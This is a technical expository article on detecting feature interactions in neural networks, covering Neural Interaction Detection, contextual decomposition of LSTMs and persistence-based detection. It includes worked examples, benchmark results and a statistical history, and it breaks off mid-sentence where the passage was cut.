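# Contextual Decomposition and Neural Interaction Detection for Explaining Feature Interactions in Neural Networks

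## What a feature interaction is and what kinds of network are involved

Neural Interaction Detection (NID) and contextual decomposition (CD) are two methods for finding which inputs a trained neural network combines with one another. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced NID, which ranks combinations of inputs using the network's weights. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced CD, which splits the values inside the network for a single prediction into a part due to some chosen words and a remainder. Both grew out of dissatisfaction with methods that score inputs one at a time. In this literature, an input is called a *feature* (a column of a table, a word, a pixel), and a *feature attribution* is a score for how much one feature contributed to a prediction.

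Suppose a network reads film reviews and outputs a positive number for praise and a negative one for complaint. "Bad" lowers the output, and "not" on its own usually lowers it too, yet "not bad" is mild praise. If each word had one fixed score and the scores were added, the phrase would score lower than either word alone. An attribution method can make the total correct by giving "not" a large positive score in this sentence, but the scores would not show that "not" raised the output only because "bad" came after it.

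Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, ran the sentence "this movie was not bad" through two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence. A smaller network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. They found that "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect in DistilBERT, while most word pairs in the smaller network, such as "movie" and "bad", had negative joint effects.

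### Non-additivity and the two-feature test

A *feature interaction* is a joint effect of two or more features that no sum of simpler functions can reproduce. A function $f$ has an interaction among the features in a set $I$ when $f$ cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out a member of $I$. The *main effect* of a feature is the part of its influence that does not depend on the other features. In the function $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2+x_3+x_4)$, an example from Tsang and colleagues, features 1 and 2 interact as a pair and features 2, 3 and 4 interact as a triple. A triple can interact only if all three of its pairs do, but all three pairs can interact without a three-way interaction. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) gives the example $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$.

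For two features that are each either present (1) or absent (0), four runs of the model are enough to check:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This difference of differences is the effect of switching on the first feature while the second is present, minus the effect of the same switch while the second is absent. If $f$ is a sum $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, the result is zero. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, explain a non-zero result geometrically. A plane passes through the four points only when the result is zero, and the size of a non-zero result measures how far the function departs from the plane.

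The smallest neural example is a single unit with a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The unit outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases, so the test gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. We call this the *AND unit*.

The result depends on which four points are chosen. Suppose the two features take the values 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The AND unit then outputs 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the test gives zero, because all four points lie where the ReLU is a straight line. The result therefore depends on what counts as "absent", and for a word or a pixel somebody has to choose a stand-in, usually called the *baseline*. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, avoid this choice by averaging over the data. Under their definition, two numeric features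 interact if the square of the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, has a positive average. But a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, on which that derivative is zero, so the derivative test doesn't detect the interaction in the AND unit.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. A classifier usually computes a raw score, the *logit*, and then converts it to a probability. CD works on the logit. If the logit is $x_1 + x_2$, the features don't interact on that scale. But logits of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, and the test gives −0.08 for these, so the features do interact on the probability scale. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether two exposures together are worse than their separate risks imply. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) reviews the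 arguments for using an additive or a multiplicative scale.

Interaction is also different from correlation, as Sorokina and colleagues stress. Two features can be correlated in the data without interacting in the model, and two independent features can interact strongly.

### What an explanation can be about

A *local* explanation covers one prediction, and a *global* explanation covers the trained network as a whole. CD gives local explanations, and NID gives global ones. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines both formally. Its local version uses the model's output for one input when only some of the features are known. Its global versions measure either how much that restricted output varies over the data or how well it predicts. Local and global explanations can disagree. For example,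 the AND unit contains an interaction, but that interaction contributes nothing to the prediction for the input (0,1) measured against a baseline of (0,0), because the first feature has the same value in both.

Detecting an interaction is different from scoring the effect of the interacting features. The 2020 paper by Tsang and colleagues uses the example of "bad" and "awful" in a hostile review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either word alone moves the output from 0 to −1 and both together move it to −1.5. The two-feature test gives $-1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 0.5$. This correctly detects an interaction, because the words are partly redundant and together lower the output by less than the sum of their separate effects. But a positive number is misleading as a measure of the pair's contribution, since the two words made the review more negative. To measure that contribution, Tsang and colleagues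 use $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, which is −1.5 here.

Many attribution methods rest on the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. A contributor's share is what it adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could join. With two features there are two orders. The first feature adds $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$ if it comes first and $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$ if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the mean of these:

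$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big]$$

For the AND unit, each feature's share is ½. The rule is attractive because it is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Fumagalli and colleagues restate the rule as giving each feature its main effect plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to.

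The price is that quite different functions end up with the same scores:

| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Two-feature test | Shapley value of each feature at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| AND unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| XOR (one or the other, not both) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

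Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR and explained it with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input. The input with both features on got the same attributions as the input with both off. Their pairwise scores differed between the two inputs, because when both features are on, a negative interaction cancels two positive main effects.

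### The networks

A *feed-forward network* passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values before it, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function $\phi$ such as the ReLU:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h^{(0)} = x$$

The output $y$ is a weighted sum of the final hidden layer, and summing creates no interactions. Interactions arise where a nonlinear activation acts on a sum that mixes several features, as in the AND unit, a hidden unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1. Giving each feature its own small network and adding the outputs avoids interactions. Refaeli and Elboher (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding a minimal set of features that provably suffices for a prediction is intractable for neural networks in general but more tractable for these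 additive ones.

A *convolutional network*, the usual design for images before attention-based models became common, slides the same small grid of weights across the image. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid and applies an activation function. Many such networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Max-pooling creates interactions by itself, as the third row of the table shows.

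A *long short-term memory network* (LSTM) reads a sequence one word at a time. After word $x_t$ it holds a memory, the cell state $c_t$, and an output vector $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory goes into the output. All three gates have the form $\sigma(Wx_t + Vh_{t-1} + b)$, each with its own weights, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The candidate $g_t$ has the same form but uses $\tanh$, whose range is −1 to 1. Every gate therefore combines the current word with the earlier ones, and the gates then multiply each other's results. Murdoch and colleagues based CD on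 these products.

In *self-attention*, the layer at the core of the transformer models behind today's language systems, all positions in the sequence exchange information at once. From the vector at each position $j$ the layer computes three others by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The new vector at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

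$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\,\big)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. *Softmax* turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because of that division, every weight depends on every word. Transformers also apply *layer normalisation*, which rescales a vector of activations to a fixed mean and spread, so each entry depends on the others.

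A *Bayesian neural network* can have any of the layouts above, but training it yields a probability distribution over the weights instead of one number per weight. In practice this distribution is approximate, and a prediction is an average over many sets of weights drawn from it. Each draw is an ordinary network, so a measure of interaction can be computed for every draw, and the spread of those values indicates how sure one can be that the interaction is there.

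### How statisticians looked for interactions

Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the search for feature interactions to the field trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, in the 1840s. These were factorial experiments, which include every combination of treatments, such as plots with one fertiliser, another, both or neither. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher supplied the standard analysis, two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). When each of two treatments is either given or withheld, it amounts to computing the difference of differences above on group averages and checking whether the result exceeds what chance would produce.

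Another approach is to fit a regression with a product term for each pair of features and let the fitting procedure discard most of them. The lasso does this by penalising the total size of the coefficients, which drives many to exactly zero. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2012) adds a rule that a product may enter only if one or both of its features also have a main effect. The AND unit illustrates why. On inputs of 0 and 1 it equals $x_1x_2$, with no main effects, but if each feature is recoded as $z = x + 1$, the same function becomes $z_1z_2 - z_1 - z_2 + 1$. A product without main effects is thus often just a result of where the scale starts. The rule also reduces the number of features that need to be measured. On a task of recognising olive oils by eight fatty acids, models with five non-zero coefficients needed four of the acids on average with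 the rule and six without it. The method still detects only product terms that the analyst has listed in advance.

Friedman and Popescu removed that restriction with a method that works on any fitted model. They average the model's predictions over the data while holding two features fixed, then compute how much of the resulting surface is not the sum of the two single-feature curves. However, the averaging evaluates the model at combinations of feature values that rarely occur in the data. Sorokina and colleagues tried the method on $x_1^3 + x_2^3$, which has no interaction, and got an interaction strength of 0.0243. After they deleted all points where both features were positive, the strength rose to 0.0824.

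Their own method, Additive Groves, trains a sum of decision trees twice, once without restriction and once with no tree allowed to use both features of the pair being tested. The method counts the pair as interacting if the restriction lowers accuracy by more than three standard deviations of the unrestricted model's results. In a test on a known formula, all the pairs without an interaction fell below this threshold and the strong interactions were far above it, but the method missed two weak ones. It can also miss a strong interaction when a third feature closely tracks one of the pair, because the restricted trees can use the third feature instead.

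Each of these tests handles one candidate at a time, or at least needs a list of candidates. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about $10^{30}$ subsets in all. At the usual 5% error rate, testing only the pairs would produce nearly 250 false alarms if no features interacted. A 224 by 224 pixel image has over a billion pairs of pixels. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, calls Shapley-based interaction scores impractical at that scale because they enumerate subsets.

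Sorokina and colleagues reduce the number of tests by testing a triple only when all its pairs have been found to interact, and likewise for larger groups. This works when large interactions are rare. In simulated data on a robot arm, they found six joints that all interact, but this required testing 28 pairs, 20 triples, 15 quadruples and 6 quintuples, and training a new model for each test. NID needs only one trained network, because its weights already show which features feed into the same hidden unit.

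## Reading interactions from the weights of a feed-forward network (2017)

NID uses only the weight matrices, so it doesn't require choosing a baseline or running the network on examples. To score a group of features, NID takes each unit in the first hidden layer and multiplies a measure of how strongly the group's features feed into the unit by a measure of how strongly the unit can affect the output. The group's score is the sum of these products over all the units.

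### Where features meet

Tsang and colleagues start with any feed-forward network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer. They prove by contradiction (Proposition 2) that if a group of features interacts in the output, at least one hidden unit must receive all of them, directly or through earlier layers.

If no hidden unit receives all three of features 1, 2 and 3, every unit in the last hidden layer misses at least one of them. These units fall into three groups: those that miss feature 1, the remaining units that miss feature 2, and the rest, which must miss feature 3. The output is therefore a constant plus three functions, each of which leaves out one of the three features. By definition, a sum of this form has no interaction among features 1, 2 and 3.

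Conversely, features that reach the same unit usually interact. Tsang (2020) states in a doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, that this happens with probability 1 if the non-zero weights are independent random draws from a continuous distribution. Exceptions require two units to cancel exactly, which random draws almost never produce. However, training does not draw weights at random, and two units can also nearly cancel, leaving an interaction too weak to matter.

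Proposition 2 alone rules out very few interactions. In a trained network almost every weight differs from zero, so every first-layer unit receives every feature, and a single unit with ten inputs could combine any of 1,013 groups of two or more features. NID therefore needs a measure of interaction strength. To keep the search short, it looks for interactions only at the first hidden layer.

### How much a hidden unit can matter

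Let $w^y$ be the weights from the last hidden layer to the output, and $W^{(2)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$ the weight matrices above the first hidden layer. NID measures the influence of the first-layer units by multiplying the absolute values of all these weights:

$$z = |w^y|^\top \, |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(2)}|$$

The entry $z_i$ for unit $i$ is the sum, over all paths from that unit to the output, of the product of the absolute values of the weights along each path. The idea comes from an algorithm that David Garson published in 1991, which continues the multiplication down to the inputs to rate single features, whereas NID stops one layer earlier, at the first hidden layer.

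Lemma 3 of the paper justifies the formula by showing that the output changes by at most $z_i$ times the change in unit $i$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the unit is also a sum over routes. Each route contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its activation functions. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so replacing every slope by 1 and every weight by its absolute value cannot make the sum smaller in magnitude, and the result is $z_i$. The same argument works for any activation function whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

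A bound of this kind can be well above the true value. Suppose a first-layer unit feeds two later units with weights 0.5 and 1, and these feed the output with weights 1 and −0.5. Then $z = 1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. But when both later units are active, the two routes cancel and the first-layer unit has no effect on the output. When only one is active, the derivative is 0.5 or −0.5, so $z$ is twice the largest effect the unit can have.

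### Why the smallest weight counts

The other number must summarise the weights with which a group $I$ feeds into a unit. NID uses the smallest of them in absolute value, so the strength of the group at unit $i$ is

$$\omega_i(I) = z_i \, \min_{j \in I} \big|W^{(1)}_{ij}\big|$$

Tsang and colleagues considered six kinds of average: the maximum, the root mean square, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the minimum. They wanted the strength to be zero if any feature in the group has zero weight, never to fall when a weight grows, and to respond less to the large weights than to the small ones. The first requirement rules out the maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean. For example, a unit with incoming weights of 2 and 0 depends on only one feature, so the strength should be zero, but the maximum is 2 and the arithmetic mean is 1.

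They chose among the other three by experiment. They trained networks on data from ten known formulas, ranked the candidate groups with each kind of average, and counted how many true interactions came before the first false one. The minimum gave the highest count.

A calculation for a unit with two inputs supports the choice. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_1x_1 + \alpha_2x_2)$ with both features between −1 and 1, and find the quadratic function that fits it best. The coefficient of the product $x_1x_2$ in that function is a natural measure of the interaction. If $m$ is the size of the smaller weight and $M$ the size of the larger, the coefficient has the size

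$$\frac{3}{4}\,m\left(1 - \frac{m^2}{5M^2}\right)$$

This lies between $0.6m$, when the two weights are equal in size, and $0.75m$, when one is much larger, so the smaller weight almost completely determines the interaction. The calculation assumes the unit has no bias.

Multiplying $z_i$ by an incoming weight also removes an ambiguity in ReLU networks. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the function the network computes. It does not change the product of $z_i$ and the incoming weight either.

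As an example, take a network with three features, two hidden units and no biases:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 1.5x_3) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2x_1 + x_2 - 0.8x_3)$$

With a single hidden layer, $z$ is just the absolute values of the output weights, 1 and 0.5. NID scores the three pairs as follows:

| Pair | First unit (z = 1) | Second unit (z = 0.5) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1.6 |
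| {2, 3} | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2 |

The pair {1, 3} ranks highest because both features have large weights into the more influential unit. Feature 1 has the largest weight in the network, but this doesn't raise the score of the pair {1, 2}, because feature 2 has a very small weight into the first unit.

### Where the score goes wrong

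Because NID takes absolute values, it cannot detect when two units cancel. Tsang and colleagues give an example of this kind to show that the converse of Proposition 2 can fail. With all weights equal to 1 or −1, it reads

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + x_2$$

When the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, the first term equals it and the second is zero. When the sum is negative, the second term equals it and the first is zero. The function therefore always equals $x_1 + x_2$, which is additive and has no interaction, but NID gives the pair a strength of 2 because each unit adds 1 to the score.

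Because the formula omits the bias, it can also produce false positives. The AND unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, and the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+5)$ both have strength 1. But if both features lie between 0 and 1, the second unit is linear over that whole range, so the features don't interact in it.

NID can also miss an interaction completely. For inputs of 0 and 1, the two-layer network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1)$ gives the same outputs as the AND unit, but it combines the two features only in the second hidden layer. Each first-layer unit has one incoming weight of zero, so the minimum is zero and NID gives the pair a strength of zero.

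*Are gene-by-environment interactions leveraged in multi-modality neural networks for breast cancer prediction?* (2024) applied NID to a network that predicts breast cancer, and described NID as designed to give a strength of zero when no interaction exists. A single unit does give zero when one of the weights is exactly zero, but trained weights seldom are. The cancelling units also show that the network as a whole can have a nonzero strength where there is no interaction. In practice, the ranking is more informative than the scores.

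### Groups of more than two features

NID can score every pair of features, but for larger groups it uses a greedy shortcut. At each first-layer unit, it sorts the features by the size of their weights, then takes the top two as a candidate group, the top three as another, and so on up to all the features. If several units yield the same group, NID adds up the strengths. With 140 first-layer units and 30 features, there are at most 4,060 candidates, out of about a billion possible groups.

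In the three-feature example, the first unit yields {1, 3} with strength 1.5 and {1, 2, 3} with strength 0.1. The second yields {2, 3} with 0.4 and {1, 2, 3} with another 0.1. The pair {1, 2} never becomes a candidate. The score of {1, 3} is now 1.5 instead of 1.6, because the second unit no longer contributes to it.

Summing over units can rank a triple above the pairs it contains, even though adding a feature to a group can never raise the minimum within one unit. Suppose three units, all with $z = 1$, have incoming weights (1, 0.9, 0.6), (0.6, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.6, 1). Each unit has a different top pair, and each of these pairs gets a total of 0.9. The triple gets 0.6 from every unit, for a total of 1.8.

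Theorem 4 of the paper gives a condition under which a group of $d$ features is sure to outrank at least one of the smaller groups obtained by dropping one feature, provided all of those smaller groups were candidates. The condition is that wherever a smaller group is a candidate at a unit, the full group is also a candidate there and keeps more than $1/d$ of the smaller group's strength. When a group outranks one of its subsets, NID can delete the subset as redundant.

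A ranking does not show where the true interactions end. To find a cutoff, Tsang and colleagues train a second model, which they call MLP-Cutoff:

$$c_K(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} g'_k(x_{I_k})$$

Each $g_i$ is a small network that receives one feature, and each $g'_k$ is a small network that receives only the features in the $k$-th group of the ranking. The method adds groups from the top of the ranking until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. In the paper's experiments, it stopped once this model was as accurate as the network used to produce the ranking.

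### Keeping main effects out of the way

An ordinary network, which the paper calls an MLP (multilayer perceptron), has no separate component for main effects. For example, one of the ten test formulas contains the term $\arcsin(0.5x_4)$, which involves a single feature. The network has to fit this curve using first-layer units, and if those units also have weights on other features, NID reports interactions that do not exist.

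MLP-M is a modified network that deals with this problem by adding a small network for each feature and summing their outputs with that of the main network. During training, an L1 penalty adds the absolute values of only the main network's weights to the error. Modelling a main effect in the main network therefore increases the penalty, while modelling it in a single-feature network does not. The penalty also pushes unneeded weights in the main network towards zero.

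Neither change helps with a network that somebody else has already trained. NID can detect interactions in such a network, but its accuracy depends on how the network was trained. Tsang and colleagues compared six ways of penalising the weights, including L1, L2 (which penalises squared weights) and penalties on whole groups of weights, and found that the kind of penalty made little difference. With 100,000 data points, all six gave average scores between 0.93 and 0.95 on the measure described below.

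### Tests on known formulas

The main test used ten formulas with ten features each, mixing products, exponentials, square roots, absolute values and trigonometric functions. Because the formulas are known, so are the true interactions. Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 data points from each formula and used a third of them to train ReLU networks with hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

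NID averaged 0.92 with both kinds of network, and Additive Groves averaged 0.87. The other methods did worse: 0.76 for Friedman and Popescu's test, 0.72 for two-way ANOVA, and 0.70 for the hierarchical lasso of Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani. ANOVA and the lasso were at a disadvantage because they rely on quadratic models, which fit many of these formulas poorly.

| Formula | Additive Groves | NID on an ordinary network | NID on MLP-M |
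|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| F2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| F4 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F6 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F8 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| F9 | 0.808 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F10 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Most of NID's lead over Additive Groves comes from F5 and F6. On the other eight formulas, Additive Groves and NID on MLP-M both average 0.93, and NID on an ordinary network averages 0.91. The test is therefore good evidence that NID is about as accurate as Additive Groves, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate.

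The single-feature networks helped on F2 and F4, which contain main effects, but hurt badly on F6. That formula includes the term $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$, a genuine three-way interaction. When one of the three features is close to 1 or −1, the term is approximately

$$c + \tfrac{1}{2}x_8^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_9^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_{10}^2$$

This is a sum of three parabolas, with no interaction. Tsang and colleagues plotted what the single-feature networks had learned for these features and found the parabolas. MLP-M had replaced the interaction with main effects, and NID gave the three pairs almost no interaction strength.

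It is debatable whether NID made a mistake here. If the network had learned an additive approximation, the low interaction strengths described it fairly. The AUC compares NID's ranking with the formula that generated the data, so it measures both how well the network learned the formula and how well NID reads the network. That suits a scientist who wants to discover interactions in the world, but a high AUC is only indirect evidence for someone who wants to know what a particular network does.

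Tsang and colleagues also tested NID on 10,000 data points with 1,000 features. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, 950 interacted, all as simple products, and NID reached an AUC of 0.984. This score is less impressive for anyone who wants to read the list from the top, because there are so many false pairs that on average about 8,000 of them rank above a true one. A few badly placed true pairs may account for much of that average.

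In tests with yes-or-no outcomes and 200 features, NID was better at finding pairs than FHIM, a matrix-factorisation method, with an AUC of 0.973 against 0.925. It did much worse than Shooter, a method that builds products of features one at a time in a logistic regression, at finding interactions of two to five features. Shooter found at least 96% of the true interactions at every size, while NID found between 19% and 30%. Shooter assumes that interactions are products, which was correct for this data. The data could also contain a three-way product when only one of its pairs appeared as a separate term, whereas the groups NID found were always nested inside one another.

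### Real data and speed

Nobody knows the true interactions in real data, so Tsang and colleagues measured how much the detected ones improved predictions. They started with a version of MLP-Cutoff that had main effects only and was less accurate than MLP-M. Then they added interactions from the top of the ranking and recorded how much of the gap in accuracy disappeared:

| Dataset | Features | Share of the gap closed | Interactions needed (median) | Average number of features in each |
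|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 99% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Hourly bike rentals | 12 | 98.8% | 12 | 4.7 |
| Higgs boson detection | 30 | 98% | 11 | 4.0 |
| Letters A–M against N–Z | 16 | 101.1% | 1 | 16 |

The percentages are not very informative, because the procedure kept adding interactions until the two models were equally accurate on held-out data. The last two columns are more useful. For house prices, the top interaction was between longitude and latitude, which makes sense because the effect of moving east depends on how far north one starts. In the letter data, NID found a single interaction among all sixteen features. A network that receives all sixteen features is an ordinary network, so this result doesn't help explain how the classifier works. It may still be correct, because there is no simple visual difference between the first and second halves of the alphabet.

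NID's clearest advantage is speed. Once the network is trained, NID needs only a few matrix multiplications and a sort, while Additive Groves trains new models for every candidate interaction. Tsang and colleagues found that NID ran orders of magnitude faster and ranked larger groups of features about as well. They measured ranking quality by the share of true interactions ranked above the first false one, at various levels of added noise.

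An independent comparison by Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues (2025), *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data*, partly supports these findings. They simulated antibody sequences in which certain combinations of amino acids affected whether the antibody bound to its target. The data had about 215 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a given amino acid was at a given position. NID was again faster by several orders of magnitude, but random forests and logic regression (which searches for combinations such as "A and (B or C)") gave the best results for interactions among three or more features. Minotto and colleagues also note that NID takes only one group of each size from each first-layer unit, so a narrow first layer can cause it to miss interactions.

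### Limits that the inventors reported

Tsang and colleagues found that NID has trouble with interacting pairs that share features, as in $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, the earlier example of three interacting pairs without a three-way interaction. NID often ranked such pairs perfectly when it scored only pairs, but the greedy version often merged them into a single triple. Tsang and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithm had failed to separate the pairs or the network had approximated them with a three-way interaction.

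Correlated features can cause NID to miss a real interaction, as they can with Additive Groves. They can also cause it to detect a false one, and Tsang and colleagues regard such errors as a problem for every interaction detection method.

They planned to extend NID to later hidden layers, but an experiment in Tsang's dissertation shows why this is hard. The data came from $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, which has two separate interactions. Tsang trained ten networks for each kind of penalty and counted the hidden units that mixed the interactions. With an L1 or L2 penalty, units in the first hidden layer kept the interactions separate. In the second layer, nearly every unit that captured one interaction also captured the other, so tracing connections into that layer would wrongly suggest that all four features interact. The experiment used only one simple formula, but it suggests that NID depends on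 the first layer for accuracy as well as speed, and that it needs the penalty to keep interactions separate there.

Tsang's own solution was a different network, Neural Interaction Transparency. It has separate blocks above a shared first layer, and a penalty limits how many features each block can use. The trained network is a sum of small functions that people can plot, but it has to be trained this way from the start.

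### Persistence Interaction Detection

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, tried to make better use of the later layers of an ordinary network. They objected that $z$ in NID loses information by reducing everything above the first hidden layer to one number per unit. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), borrows from persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that studies which features of a shape remain visible at different scales.

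PID removes every connection from the network, then restores them from the largest weight to the smallest. A group's *birth* is the size of the last weight needed to link its features to the output, as a fraction of the largest weight in the network. Its *death* is the size of the smaller weight that later connects another feature to the same path. The group's strength is the gap between the two. PID does this separately for each first-layer unit, because otherwise a feature that had already joined one group could never form another. It then squares the gaps and adds them up over the units. The strength of a pair is the sum of the strengths of all the groups that contain it.

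In the three-feature example, the largest weight is 2. Features 1 and 3 connect to the first unit at 1 and 0.75, but the unit connects to the output at only 0.5, so the birth of {1, 3} is 0.5. Its death is 0.05, where feature 2 joins, which leaves a gap of 0.45. At the second unit, {2, 3} has a birth of 0.25 and a death of 0.1, so its gap is 0.15. PID therefore ranks these pairs in the same order as NID, although NID multiplies the weights along a path and PID uses the weakest connection on the path as the birth.

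Liu and colleagues proved that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in PID's strengths. If no weight, measured as a fraction of the largest, changes by more than $\delta$, then the strength of any group that PID finds both before and after the change differs by at most $12N\delta$, where $N$ is the number of first-layer units. This is useful because an extra round of training should not overturn an explanation.

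However, PID lacks NID's protection against rescaling. Multiplying the incoming weights of the first unit in the example by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the function unchanged, but feature 2 now connects to the unit before the unit connects to the output. The pair {1, 3} no longer has its own birth, and {2, 3} ranks first. An L1 penalty during training reduces this problem because it favours one scaling over the others.

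To compare PID with NID, Liu and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same ten formulas and applied both methods to each one. PID averaged an AUC of 0.957 and NID 0.951. When they made the L1 penalty ten times stronger, the averages fell to 0.885 and 0.876, so the strength of the penalty mattered far more than the choice of method. With the stronger penalty, even ordinary networks replaced the three-way interaction in F6 with main effects, so the problem is not limited to MLP-M.

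Training also affected NID's scores. NID averaged 0.951 in these experiments, compared with the 0.92 its inventors had reported for ordinary networks with the same layer sizes and formulas. On F9 its score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Liu and colleagues observed that both PID and NID generally did better when the network predicted better. They suggested that the two methods scored so similarly because the later layers played only a small part in these networks. If so, the ten formulas are a poor test of whether PID handles those layers better than NID.

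They also used the detected interactions to improve another model. For each of five datasets, they took the top ten groups, combined the values in each group into a new feature, and trained a random forest with these features added. PID's features gave the best average AUC on four datasets and tied with NID's on the Higgs data. The largest difference was on data from a contest about Amazon employees' access rights, where PID's features gave 0.846 and NID's 0.832, but on every dataset the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The contest's winning entry ignored a feature called ROLE_CODE when combining features, which favours PID, because its top ten groups also left that feature out while NID's included it.

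Both methods rely on each first-layer weight belonging to one fixed input, which is not the case in convolutional, recurrent or attention-based networks. Later work applied NID to such networks by training a feed-forward surrogate to imitate them. Liu and colleagues instead adapted PID to a small convolutional network by writing out the convolution as one large weight matrix. They considered a global list of interacting pixels meaningless, because the same object can appear anywhere in a picture. So they multiplied each weight by the activation passing through it for a particular image, which gave a local explanation of that image. The resulting maps roughly traced the outlines of boots and other clothes, but Liu and colleagues had no known interactions to check the maps against and called the experiment exploratory.

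## Splitting the activations of an LSTM (2018)

An LSTM applies the same weight matrices to every word in a sentence, so a ranking based on weights, like NID's, can't show which words the network combined. CD works with the activations for one sentence instead. The user chooses a phrase, and CD goes through the sentence word by word, splitting each activation into the sum of a phrase part and a remainder. The phrase part of the final output is the phrase's score.

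### Scoring single words

CD grew out of a method for scoring single words. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the fact that the cell state is a running sum of the new content from each step, scaled down by the forget gates of the later steps. After $T$ words it is

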